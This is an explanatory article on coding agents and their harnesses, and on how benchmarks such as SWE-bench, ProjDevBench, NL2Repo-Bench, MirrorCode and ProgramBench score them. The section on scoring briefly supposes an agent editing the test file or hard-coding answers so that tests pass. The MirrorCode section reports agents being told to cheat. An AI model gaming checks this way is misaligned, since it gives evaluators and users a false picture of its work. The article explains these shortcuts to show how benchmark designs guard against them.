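# Measuring Claude Code and similar coding agents on real-world software development

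## Coding agents, their harnesses and how they are scored

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, reading files, running commands, editing code and deciding when to stop. Programmers use them to fix bugs, add features and write whole programs, usually by typing a request into a terminal and letting the agent work for minutes or hours. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI (command-line interface) are two of the best known. Earlier coding assistants completed the line or function a programmer was typing, and the programmer could judge the suggestion by reading it. An agent returns a changed project, and evaluating the change requires dedicated tools.

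### One small task, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program, so a second piece of software, the harness, does those things on its behalf. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" through the loop that Claude Code runs:

1. The harness sends the model the request, along with standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of every tool that the model may ask for.
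2. The model replies with a request to run `npm test`, the project's test command. The harness runs it and adds the output, three failures, to the conversation.
3. The model asks for the contents of `auth.ts` and of its test file, and the harness returns them.
4. The model sends an edit to `auth.ts` and asks for the tests again. The harness changes the file on disk and reruns the tests. All three pass.
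5. The model replies in plain text that it has fixed the bug. This reply contains no tool request, so the harness ends the loop.

The run produces a patch, which is the difference between the files before and after it. The loop ended because the model's last message didn't call a tool. The tests had passed in this case, but the same message would have ended the loop even if the model had never run them.

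*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex CLI, but OpenAI and Anthropic define "turn" differently. Anthropic counts each round trip between the model and its tools as a turn, so the session above has four. OpenAI counts everything from the user's message to the final reply as one turn, however many tool calls that includes, so the same session has only one. A limit or average given in turns is therefore hard to interpret unless the product is named.

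Each call to the model includes the whole conversation so far, so the total text sent over a session grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Providers can reuse their earlier computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, and Bolin reports that the computation needed to run the model then grows only linearly. Every model also has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (the units of text that models read and write) that the input and output of one call can contain together, and a long session will reach this limit.

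### What belongs to the harness

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines the harness as everything around the model. The harness supplies the model's tools and controls what text reaches it. Many researchers call this the "scaffold", but Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, uses "scaffolding" for assembling the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for what runs afterwards. Here "harness" covers both.

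*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) is the most detailed public comparison of harness designs. It examines the source code of 13 open harnesses and places each on 12 dimensions in three layers: how the loop runs, how the agent reaches files and commands, and how it handles context, memory and the choice of model. Seven of the 13 use the plain loop shown above as their main structure. The rest include Agentless, which sends the model through a fixed series of stages, and Moatless Tools, which explores many possible sequences of edits as a tree and scores the branches. Most harnesses also add a second mechanism to the basic loop, such as retrying after a failed test. Rombaut left out Claude Code and Cursor because their code was not open to inspection, and ran no benchmarks, so the taxonomy describes how harnesses differ but not which differences matter. A later study by Darrigol, Vu, Wiltberger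 and a co-author does include Claude Code. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a blog post on their work, they analysed about four million lines of code from eleven harnesses and sorted them into seven subsystems.

The system prompt is the part users see least. OpenAI ships Codex CLI with separate instructions for particular models, so changing the model may also change the instructions. The harness also adds text as the work goes on. Codex CLI adds the current folder and which files the model may write to, and Claude Code adds a note when a file the model read earlier has changed on disk.

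Users can add their own instructions in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session, `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code and `AGENTS.md` for many others. Santos, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents*, collected 328 such files from 100 popular projects that used Claude Code. Of these, 72.6% described the software architecture that the agent should follow, and 35.4% gave guidelines for testing. An agent in a real project may therefore start with a good deal of guidance that it would not have in a benchmark repository without such a file.

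Rombaut counted between zero and 37 tools per harness, but every harness that lets the model decide what to do next gives it some way to read, search, edit and execute code. A single shell tool is enough, since shell commands can do all four. The harness also enforces permissions. When a rule or a user blocks a tool call in Claude Code, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and usually tries another approach.

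But harnesses differ in what they do when the context window fills. Rombaut found seven strategies in 13 harnesses. Claude Code compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary and keeping the recent exchanges. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the session may be lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in `CLAUDE.md`, which the harness sends again with every request. The choice of strategy might matter a lot for a task that runs all day, though it doesn't matter for a ten-minute bug fix.

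Subagents are another way to save context. The main agent gives part of the job, such as a search through hundreds of files, to a second agent. In Claude Code, only the second agent's final reply comes back. OpenCode, an open-source agent, offers ready-made specialist subagents, including one that explores code and by default cannot write files. Codex CLI lets the model choose when to start, message and close subagents, which can be nested up to a set depth.

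Anthropic's developer kit for the Claude Code loop doesn't limit steps or spending unless the user sets a cap. In the `auth.ts` example, a cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped the agent after it had read the files and before it edited anything. An agent's score under a tight cap therefore partly reflects the cap. The score also partly reflects the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before each reply.

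Both the model and the harness can therefore affect a benchmark score, so the score describes a configuration, meaning one model in one harness with fixed settings. "One model" is a slight simplification, since the version of Codex CLI that Rombaut examined used four: one to write code, one to rate the risk of tool calls and two to maintain its memory of past sessions.

### The agents that evaluators compare

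Four commercial products and two open harnesses that researchers use for comparison appear repeatedly in the evaluations. In the table, the tool counts and the handling of a full context window come from Rombaut (early 2026) for the four harnesses with open code, and from Anthropic for Claude Code.

| Agent | Maker | Models it can run | Tools | When the context window fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
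| Claude Code | Anthropic | Claude models | 14 in the main list | Summarises older history |
| Cursor's command-line agent, now Grok Build | SpaceX | Several companies' models | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Gemini CLI | Google | Gemini models only | 17 or more | Summarises, then has the model check the summary for losses |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | Any model behind a compatible interface | About 20 or more | Summarises, between or during turns |
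| OpenCode | Open-source project | Many companies' models | 18 or more | Cuts old tool output, then summarises |
| mini-SWE-agent | Princeton and Stanford researchers | Any | 1 | Crashes |

Cursor began as a code editor with an agent inside it, and SpaceX bought the company in August 2026. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 30 November that Cursor is now called Grok Build and keeps its harness. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), SpaceX's own terminal tool now also uses Cursor's harness and can run models from Anthropic and Google, as well as several open-weight models, which anybody can download. OpenAI had planned to cut off access to its models on 12 November but has extended it with no end date.

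Google has moved individual users of Gemini CLI to a closed-source successor, Antigravity CLI. In October, Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review* found that Gemini CLI was still open source and still worked with an access key, but had not accepted personal Google accounts since 18 June. Shortly before that change, conniewang (2026) explained in *Gemini CLI 遷移* that companies with enterprise licences would keep their access. Evaluations from before these changes use the old names, and some papers write "CursorAgent".

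Codex CLI sends requests to models in the format of OpenAI's Responses API, so a user can connect it to any server that supports that format, including one running another company's model. That model may not work well with Codex CLI's tools and instructions, which were written for OpenAI's models.

Unlike the other harnesses, mini-SWE-agent is deliberately minimal. Its core is about 100 lines of Python. The model gets one tool, the bash shell, and every step adds to the conversation until the work ends or the context window overflows. The project's page on the Python package index, PyPI's *Nano SWE Agent*, recommends it to researchers who want to focus on the language model. The "Bash Only" leaderboard for the SWE-bench benchmark runs every model in mini-SWE-agent so that they all use the same harness.

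### From a finished patch to a score

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 101 command-line tasks, describes the usual way to test an agent as having four parts: an environment, a starting state, an instruction and a verifier. The environment is normally a container, an isolated system with the necessary software installed, so that every attempt starts from the same place and cannot damage anything outside. For coding tasks, the starting state is a repository, the project's files as they stood at some moment. The agent gets the instruction and works until it stops or reaches a limit. The verifier then inspects what the agent left behind, most often by running tests, because an evaluator cannot take the agent's closing message as evidence that it completed the task.

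Those tests are usually hidden, meaning the agent cannot see them while it works. In the `auth.ts` example, the agent could read the test file, and nothing in the loop prevented it from editing that file instead of the code. It could also have written code that gave the right answers for only the three cases in the file. Hidden tests prevent the simple forms of both shortcuts.

The verifier returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With N tasks, and V(x) for the verdict on task x, the pass rate is

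R = (V(x₁) + V(x₂) + … + V(x_N)) / N

On a benchmark of 101 tasks, each task is worth just under one percentage point. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, so a patch that passes nineteen of twenty tests scores the same as an empty one. Some benchmarks instead report the share of tests passed, which produces higher numbers that cannot be compared with pass rates.

A verifier can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues check that each task's verifier accepts a reference solution and rejects an attempt that does nothing. These checks catch the crudest faults, but they cannot catch a test that rejects a correct solution because it differs from the reference, or one that lets a subtle error through.

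Scores vary by chance, so careful evaluators run every task several times and average the results. A task that passes in two of three attempts counts as two thirds. The share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts is a different measure, and it is always equal to or higher than the average. Some harnesses blur this distinction by making many attempts internally. Agentless, as set up in its original paper, generated about 40 candidate patches per problem and chose one by majority vote. Rombaut points out that such a system may beat one that writes better individual patches, and readers cannot tell this from a single score.

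Most of this design goes back to SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues published in 2023. They collected 2,294 cases from 12 open-source Python projects in which a developer had fixed a reported problem and added or changed tests along with the fix. For each case, the benchmark restores the project to its state just before the fix, gives the agent the text of the problem report, and runs the developer's tests on the result. The agent solves the case if the tests that failed before the real fix and passed after it now pass, and the tests that passed before still pass. This design is appealing because the tasks and tests come from real projects, so the benchmark's creators don't have to write them.

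Some of the problem reports were too vague to act on and some tests were too narrow, so in 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's makers had software developers screen the tasks. This left a subset of 500, called SWE-bench Verified. The subset no longer separates the leading agents. Even mini-SWE-agent scored 74% on it with Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, according to PyPI, and stronger models have since left few tasks on which agents' results can differ. The reports and their fixes have also been public for years, so models may have been trained on the answers, and some reports contain the solution.

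Hidden tests remain the most common evidence on coding agents, since a computer can run them on thousands of patches with little effort. Other evaluators list the criteria a human reviewer would use, such as whether a change fits the project's conventions, and have people or another model check the code against them. Simulated workplaces give the agent a series of connected jobs or a scripted colleague. RealCLI, for example, gives the agent the specification piece by piece and revises it midway. In a harness swap, the evaluator runs the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses. Field data come from working developers, either through trials that compare their work with and without an agent or through records of what happened to agents' changes in real projects.

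## Building a project from a written specification

In SWE-bench, the agent makes a small change to a working project. Other benchmarks give the agent a description of a program and little or no code, so it has to decide which files to create, write them, set up the build and judge when the program is complete. ProjDevBench, from February 2026, is especially useful for comparing products because it tested six commercial agents, five of them with more than one model.

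### Twenty university course projects

For *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with about 2,800 problems from an online judge, a website that compiles and tests students' programs for undergraduate computer science courses. They dropped the purely algorithmic exercises and kept about 100 that needed features of a real project, such as several files, a build configuration or state that persists between commands. From these they chose problems that had clear specifications and thorough tests and that students had found difficult, and they removed any whose tests could be passed with a shortcut. That left 20 problems, mostly in C++, including a bookstore system, a train-ticket system and interpreters for BASIC, Scheme and Python.

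In 15 of the 20 projects, the agent receives part of the code and must complete it. In the other five, it starts with no code. Lu and colleagues call the first group "easy" and the second "hard", but the labels only describe the starting point. The "easy" projects vary widely in difficulty. One is a program that adds two numbers, and another is the Python interpreter, on which five models in Claude Code averaged 9.20 out of 100. The same five averaged 97.87 on one of the "hard" file-storage projects.

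The agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Augment. Each configuration made one pass through the 20 problems with no time limit. An agent submits its work to the judge, reads the verdict (for example "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded") and can then revise and resubmit. Each problem allows between 2 and 18 submissions, and only the best one counts. Most hidden-test benchmarks give no such feedback, so these scores are probably higher than a single attempt without feedback would earn. The agents also had full internet access, so they may have found published solutions. Lu and colleagues also list students' average scores, but those averages include every failed draft, so they can't be compared fairly with scores that count only the best submission.

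The execution score gives partial credit. If test i has weight wᵢ, then

execution score = 100 × (sum of wᵢ over the tests passed) / (sum of wᵢ over all tests)

A second score comes from code review. Scripts check fixed rules, such as a ban on certain library headers or on changes to template files. A language model judges what a script can't easily check, such as readability, or whether the bookstore program keeps its main data permanently in memory, which is against the rules. The final score is 80% execution and 20% review. Codex CLI with GPT-5 had the highest final score in the study, 77.85 (0.8 × 76.73 + 0.2 × 82.31). E2EDevBench, a 2025 benchmark of new Python packages, also combines tests with a model's judgment.

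Lu and colleagues compared the model's reviews with those of human experts. On yes-or-no questions about whether a submission broke a rule, the model's accuracy was 85.2%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.71. The model's errors hardly affect the ranking, because the review counts for so little of the final score. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 had the best review score, 7 points above Codex CLI with GPT-5, but that lead added only 1.4 points to its final score.

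| Agent | Model | Execution, partial code given (15 tasks) | Execution, from scratch (5 tasks) | Review | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 | 79.24 | 69.22 | 82.31 | 77.85 |
| Codex CLI | Sonnet 4.5 | 66.07 | 31.88 | 71.98 | 60.41 |
| Cursor | Gemini 3 Pro | 72.87 | 71.47 | 86.51 | 75.32 |
| Cursor | GPT-5 | 69.74 | 67.80 | 82.23 | 71.85 |
| Cursor | Sonnet 4.5 | 71.12 | 60.17 | 80.87 | 70.88 |
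| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 66.85 | 54.47 | 89.31 | 68.87 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5 | 50.69 | 50.59 | 84.03 | 57.34 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.57 | 35.53 | 83.80 | 68.61 |

All of these models date from 2025, and the leaderboard on Lu and colleagues' project page still lists no newer ones. The table is therefore out of date on models, but it is still useful for comparing harnesses. Gemini CLI's execution score fell from 74.57 on projects with partial code to 35.53 on projects from scratch, while the same model in Cursor lost less than 2 points.

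### GPT-5 in five harnesses

GPT-5 scored 77.85 in Codex CLI, 72.35 in Augment, 71.85 in Cursor, 61.73 in GitHub Copilot and 57.34 in Claude Code, a spread of about 20 points. Sonnet 4.5 varied about half as much, from 60.41 in Codex CLI to 70.88 in Cursor. Not every model worked best in its own maker's harness. GPT-5 did, but Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher in Cursor and Augment than in Claude Code, and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher in Cursor than in Gemini CLI.

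There are so few problems that raising one from zero to full marks adds 5 points to the overall execution score and 20 points to the from-scratch score. *TheBotCompany* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code's execution scores, out of 80, on each of the five from-scratch problems. With Sonnet 4.5 they are 0, 7.5, 62.2, 68.2 and 80, so two problems account for most of the lost points. Gemini CLI's fall could also be due to just one or two problems.

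Their own experiment has the same weakness. They ran Sonnet 4.5 in a harness that organises several agents into a team, and the average score over the five problems rose from 43.6 to 53.2. They attribute the gain directly to coordination between the agents. But the score on one problem, a scoreboard for programming contests, went from 0 to 48, which is enough to account for the whole 9.6-point rise in the average. The changes on the other four problems cancel out. Coordination may well have caused the improvement on the scoreboard problem, but one run isn't enough to show that it would do so again.

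The 26-point gap in execution score between GPT-5 in Codex CLI and GPT-5 in Claude Code is harder to attribute to chance. It is about as large as the drop from five of the 20 problems going from full marks to zero. Lu and colleagues also report a statistically significant difference between Cursor and Claude Code (p < 0.05 in a paired t-test). But they ran each configuration only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

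Even if a rerun gave the same 26 points, the cause would still be unclear. Two harnesses differ in many ways, and the agents could choose how many of their submissions to use. Running GPT-5 in Claude Code also presumably required translating between the two companies' formats, and a poor translation could lower the score even if nothing was wrong with the harness.

### Why submissions failed

Lu and colleagues report that the judge accepted 27.38% of submissions. This acceptance rate is different from the share of problems solved. An agent that fails three times and passes on its fourth submission has solved its problem with an acceptance rate of 25%. The 16 configurations made 320 attempts at problems in total, but the judge accepted 484 submissions because some problems have several parts that agents submit separately.

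| Verdict | Submissions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 484 | 27.38% | |
| Wrong answer | 740 | 41.86% | In the bookstore system, a search for the keyword "math" also matched "mathematics" |
| Time limit exceeded | 246 | 13.91% | The contest scoreboard sorted all the teams again after every update |
| Runtime error | 124 | 7.01% | The Scheme interpreter overflowed its stack on recursive functions |
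| Compile error | 80 | 4.52% | An agent left its test code, with a second `main()` function, in a big-integer library |
| Memory leak | 62 | 3.51% | The BASIC interpreter never released memory when a number conversion failed partway through an expression |
| Memory limit exceeded | 24 | 1.36% | A file-storage program kept its index in memory and used 8.2 MiB where the limit was 6 |
| Other | 8 | 0.45% | |

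Some wrong answers came from missing features. In the train-ticket system, every agent wrote the user accounts and the train search but left out seat management. The scoreboard failed because its code was correct but slow. Sorting all N teams after each of K updates takes work proportional to K × N log N, while a structure that moves only the affected team takes work proportional to K log N. For 1,000 teams, the slow version does about 1,000 times as much work, but a small test would not reveal the problem.

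The code review found mistakes that have little to do with programming. Some agents committed their changes locally but never pushed them to the server, so the submission lacked the finished work. Others gave the executable the wrong name.

Problems that took more tokens tended to have lower scores. Across the 20 problems, averaged over five models in Claude Code, the Spearman rank correlation between tokens and final score was −0.73, where −1 would mean that ranking the problems by tokens exactly reversed their ranking by score. Adding two numbers took 0.42 million tokens and scored 98.80, while the Scheme interpreter took 13.31 million and scored 20.36. Because harder problems both take longer and score lower, this correlation would appear even if every extra hour of work improved the result. An evaluator would have to vary the amount of work on the same problem to find out whether longer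 work helps or hurts.

### Python libraries and command-line tools

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) raised the limit on the number of rounds an agent could take from 50 to 200, and scores rose steadily at every level of difficulty. This suggests that more work on a given task helps, at least up to a point.

The benchmark has 104 tasks, and in each one the agent rebuilds an existing open-source Python library. The agent starts with an empty folder and a specification, which averages about 18,800 tokens, and has no time limit. The result is graded with the original project's test suite, and the score is the average share of tests passed. Annotators wrote the specifications by working backwards from the code. Because the original tests call functions by name, each specification has to give the name and signature of everything the tests use. It also describes the expected folder structure, so much of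 the design is settled before the agent starts.

The leading configurations all used Sonnet 4.5, which passed 40.2% of tests in Claude Code, 39.9% in OpenHands (an open-source harness) and 39.2% in Cursor. Scores were lower on larger libraries, falling in Claude Code from 51.8% on those of up to 1,500 lines to 25.1% on those of 4,000 or more. No configuration passed the full test suite for more than five of the 104 libraries. Many programs failed before their logic ran, because a module could not be imported or a function's signature did not match the tests.

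*NL2Repo-Bench* concludes from the three nearly equal scores that the model matters much more than the harness. *ProjDevBench* suggests the opposite, at least for GPT-5. The number of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. On the ten web-development libraries, Sonnet 4.5 scored 56.9% in Claude Code, 44.0% in Cursor and 37.3% in OpenHands. A benchmark with only those ten tasks would have reported a harness effect of about 20 points, which nearly disappears in the average over all 104 tasks.

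GPT-5, running in OpenHands, scored only 21.7%. It averaged 78 turns per task against 182 for Sonnet 4.5, and in 84.5% of tasks it never declared the work finished. It typically stopped to ask whether it should proceed, with nobody there to answer. ProjDevBench, by contrast, prompted the agent to submit its work, study the errors and try again, and GPT-5 came first there when run in Codex CLI. A test without a user penalises questions that a real user might welcome. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) instead evaluates project building as an interactive task.

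Tests that call functions by name can also fail a correct program whose internal structure differs from what the tests expect. *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing only what a user of the program would see. In its April 2026 benchmark, CLI-Tool-Bench, agents build 94 command-line tools in Python, JavaScript and Go. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, the workspace holds only the specification, though the specification fixes much of the program's structure. The paper therefore overstates the case when it criticises *NL2Repo-Bench* for giving agents ready-made skeletons.

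In CLI-Tool-Bench, the agent gets the tool's cleaned-up documentation, the full text of its help pages and one working example for each type of command. It works offline in an empty folder and, unlike in MirrorCode, can't run the original tool. The evaluators install the new tool and the original in identical containers and run the same commands in both, with 50 test cases for each type of command. A case passes if the new tool finishes without an error, makes the same changes to files as the original, and produces output containing the same information, checked in that order. GPT-5.4 does the last check, and Hu and colleagues found that its judgments agreed closely with human judgments on 1,000 pairs of outputs.

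Across seven models, each run in both OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, 77% of the tools installed. On average, 59% of cases ran without an error, 46% also made the right file changes, and 30% did both and printed the right information. One tool that was supposed to delete files ran without an error but deleted nothing, so a test that checked only for error messages would have passed it.

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, did best, with an average of 43.78% over the two harnesses. GPT-5.4 reached 30.35%. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 came last with 10.61%, mainly because only 45% of its tools installed. Sonnet took about seven steps per task and often stopped right after writing the code. In several Go projects, it never tried to compile the program. The result is surprising because Sonnet 4.6's predecessor led *NL2Repo-Bench* four months earlier. It may not hold for Claude Code, which Hu and colleagues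 did not run.

Six of the seven models scored higher in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, and the seventh scored the same in both. Kimi K2.5 gained the most, from 36.41% to 51.16%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a bare shell suits this kind of work. When a library was missing from one project, agents in OpenHands opened a browser and filled their context with web pages, while those in mini-SWE-agent read the short error message and installed the package. Each configuration had only one attempt per tool, but a difference across six models is less likely to be due to chance than a difference in one.

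Token use was a poor predictor of score. MiniMax M2.5 in OpenHands used about 4.2 million tokens per tool and scored 30.11%, while GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent used about 21,000, at a cost of nine cents, and scored 31.82%. Surprisingly, agents scored slightly higher on average on tools of more than 4,000 lines than on medium-sized ones. This may be because larger projects have much longer documentation, which gives the agent a better specification, but nobody has tested this explanation.

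### Models from later in 2026

Scores on *NL2Repo-Bench* have risen substantially. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), a November paper on training coding models, reports 75.3% for Claude Opus 5, 56.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It ran its own models in Claude Code but does not say where the figures for these closed models come from. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI on 30 of the tasks, ten from each difficulty level. The agent passed 67.7% of tests, and an average task took 27 minutes and cost about $3. When the agent could delegate work to subagents, it passed 70.6% of tests and the average cost rose to $11.56 per task. A smaller trial of Claude Code with Opus 5.5 showed a similar pattern.

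Part of any rise may come from training on this particular kind of task. *From Repositories to Training Environments* built 10,159 exercises in which an agent reconstructs a whole project, and trained a small open-weight model on successful solutions to about half of them. The model's *NL2Repo-Bench* score rose from 23.8% to 46.4%, slightly above the 45.1% the paper reports for GPT-5.5. It gained between 1 and 7 points on four other benchmarks, so the training also helped with other work, but much of the improvement was specific to building projects from a specification.

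A model can pass most of a library's tests without finishing the library. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models once each on *NL2Repo-Bench* and counted only libraries that passed every test. Opus 5 finished 22.1% of them, and most models finished around 10%. Ding and colleagues suspect that the benchmark lowers these scores, because its specifications omit requirements that the tests enforce. To avoid this problem, they built a new benchmark of 186 projects in 11 programming languages. An engineer working with a language model first wrote tests of what a user can observe, then wrote a specification that covers everything tested. Language models then searched the tasks for mismatches and repaired them.

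The first two columns of figures below come from Ding and colleagues, and the last from *From Repositories to Training Environments*.

| Model | E2E-SWE, every test passed | NL2Repo-Bench, every test passed | NL2Repo-Bench, average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 22.1% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 7.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 12.5% | 45.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 22.2% | 9.6% | 48.9% |

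All 13 models finished a larger share of the E2E-SWE projects, even though the originals are longer, with a median of 7,360 lines of code. This is indirect evidence for the suspicion about faulty tasks. The ranking also depends on the measure. GLM-5.2 passes a slightly larger share of tests than GPT-5.5 on *NL2Repo-Bench* but finishes fewer than half as many E2E-SWE projects.

Ding and colleagues also checked their own tasks for faults. They had Opus 5 examine the failures in 744 attempts by four models, and it attributed 29 of them to faults in the task. Removing the faulty tests would have turned 16 failures, or 2.2% of all attempts, into successes. Opus 5 was one of the four models and could have misjudged some cases. However, the rate would have to be many times higher to change the overall results.

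Longer work helped here too. When Ding and colleagues raised the effort setting step by step for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both models used more tokens and finished more projects, up to the second-highest setting. At the maximum setting, Opus 4.8 used many more tokens but did not finish more projects.

Every project is public, so a model may have partly memorized the original. Ding and colleagues measured the share of sequences of 12 consecutive code tokens in an agent's program that also appear in the original. This overlap exceeded half on 24 to 30 of the 186 projects for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but never exceeded 23% for any GPT model. Opus 5 finished the high-overlap projects 9.6 percentage points more often than the others, but Fable 5 did not finish them more often. Memorization probably explains at most a small part of the scores.

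All of the E2E-SWE results come from one simple harness, similar to mini-SWE-agent, so they compare models but don't show how Claude Code or Codex CLI would do on the same projects. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does test production agents. An agent must pass all of a task's hidden tests, which have been shown to reject deliberately wrong programs. The current release has 17 tasks, so one task changes an agent's pass rate by almost 6 percentage points.

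## Rebuilding an existing program without its source code

A written specification can leave out something that the tests require, as Ding and colleagues suspected of *NL2Repo-Bench*. Two 2026 benchmarks, MirrorCode and ProgramBench, try to avoid this by giving the agent a working copy of the program. The agent can run it any number of times on any input but can't read its source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of MirrorCode and none of ProgramBench's 200 programs, although both benchmarks count a program as solved only if the agent's version passes every test.

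### The original program as the answer key

Both benchmarks grade programs much as CLI-Tool-Bench does, by giving the original and the agent's version the same input and comparing what they do. This method suits very large programs because nobody has to work out the right answer by hand, and because it works whatever language the agent chose and however it arranged the code. DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 changes to existing codebases, has no reference program to compare against, so people had to write its tests, as *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* explains.

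The original program also makes it possible to produce tests in bulk. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) used an agent to read each program's source, try many inputs and keep writing tests to reach code that no test had yet run. This produced 248,853 tests, a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 programs, these tests ran 79.7% of the lines of code on average, against 56.8% for the projects' own tests. On twelve programs whose developers maintain similar end-to-end tests, the generated tests covered 62% of the code, against 66% for the developers' tests. The generated tests covered 47% of FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, so an agent rebuilding it could leave out a good part and still pass.

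A test can also run a line of code without checking that it works correctly. Yang and colleagues ran their tests on a trivially wrong dummy program, which passed 18.5% of them. After they required stronger checks, it passed 3.7%, and they deleted those remaining tests. The tests don't measure speed or memory use, so a version that runs hundreds of times slower than the original can pass them all.

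### MirrorCode

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released the MirrorCode benchmark in June 2026. It developed the benchmark with METR, which measures what AI agents can do without help. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and compression and cryptography tools. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* focuses most on gotree, a toolkit for handling evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, also lists pkl, a configuration language from Apple (61,000 lines), and qsv_select (87,000 lines), which only selects and reorders columns of data. The count for qsv_select presumably covers the whole qsv toolkit, of which column selection is one command. If so, a target's line count can greatly exceed the amount of code the agent has to reproduce.

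The agent gets the program, its documentation and some example tests. It works in a container with no internet access or third-party libraries, using a simple harness with a shell, a file editor and compaction. Another tool runs the agent's code on the example tests and returns the results without ending the session. The remaining tests, 34% on average, stay hidden. The agent's code is scored in a separate container without the original program, so the agent can't submit a wrapper that calls it. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

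For the launch results, attempts had no time limit and, except on the largest programs, a budget of one billion tokens each. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and those models could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

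Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they don't count as solved under the benchmark's rule. Clark quotes the MirrorCode paper as reporting that Opus 4.7 also reimplemented pkl, but The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large programs. Both can be right if pkl, like gotree, was a near miss that the paper counts as reimplemented.

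Across all models and attempts, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run above 99%. The hardest was ruff, which checks and formats Python code. Every tested model could reliably rebuild the small programs. If all ten small programs are among the 17, agents perfectly rebuilt only seven of the other 15. The current leaderboard drops the small programs, gives each attempt seven days and ten billion tokens, and has agents write each program in two languages, usually Go and Ada, so its scores can't be compared with the 56%.

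METR had hoped for tasks long enough to challenge new models, but it conceded that MirrorCode was less representative than hoped and that models had partly saturated it during its development. METR said this in a reply in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's main test suite.

### ProgramBench

ProgramBench came out in May 2026, a month before the full MirrorCode results. Its 200 programs range from 212 lines of code to 2.7 million, with a median of 8,635, and include FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The agent gets the program, its user documentation and any sample files the agent could not make itself, such as images. The agent chooses which programming language to write in. Yang and colleagues ran nine models in mini-SWE-agent, with limits of 1,000 steps and six hours.

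None of the nine models solved any of the programs. Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of programs, Opus 4.6 on 2.5% and Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%, and the other six models did so on none. About a week later GPT-5.5 solved the first one, cmatrix, which fills the terminal with an animation of falling characters. John Yang recounts in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026) that GPT-5.5 wrote its version in Python, although the original is in another language. He guessed that a model would reach 80% in a year to a year and a half. These results, like MirrorCode's launch figures, predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

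### Why one model scored 56% and 0%

| | MirrorCode at launch | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can run | About two thirds | None |
| Limits per attempt | One billion tokens for most programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and six hours |
| Programming language | Set by the task | Agent's choice |
| Condition for success | Every test passed | Every test passed |
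| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

Requiring every test to pass is a strict requirement. If a program had an independent 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, its chance of passing them all would be about 1 in 2,300 (0.99⁷⁷⁰). At 99.9% per test, it would be 46%. The true odds are better than this because real failures cluster, with one missing feature failing many tests together. But the calculation shows how two programs of nearly equal quality can get opposite results. The requirement can't explain most of the gap between the benchmarks, however, because both have it, and relaxing it to 95% of tests raises Opus 4.7's score on ProgramBench only from 0% to 3%.

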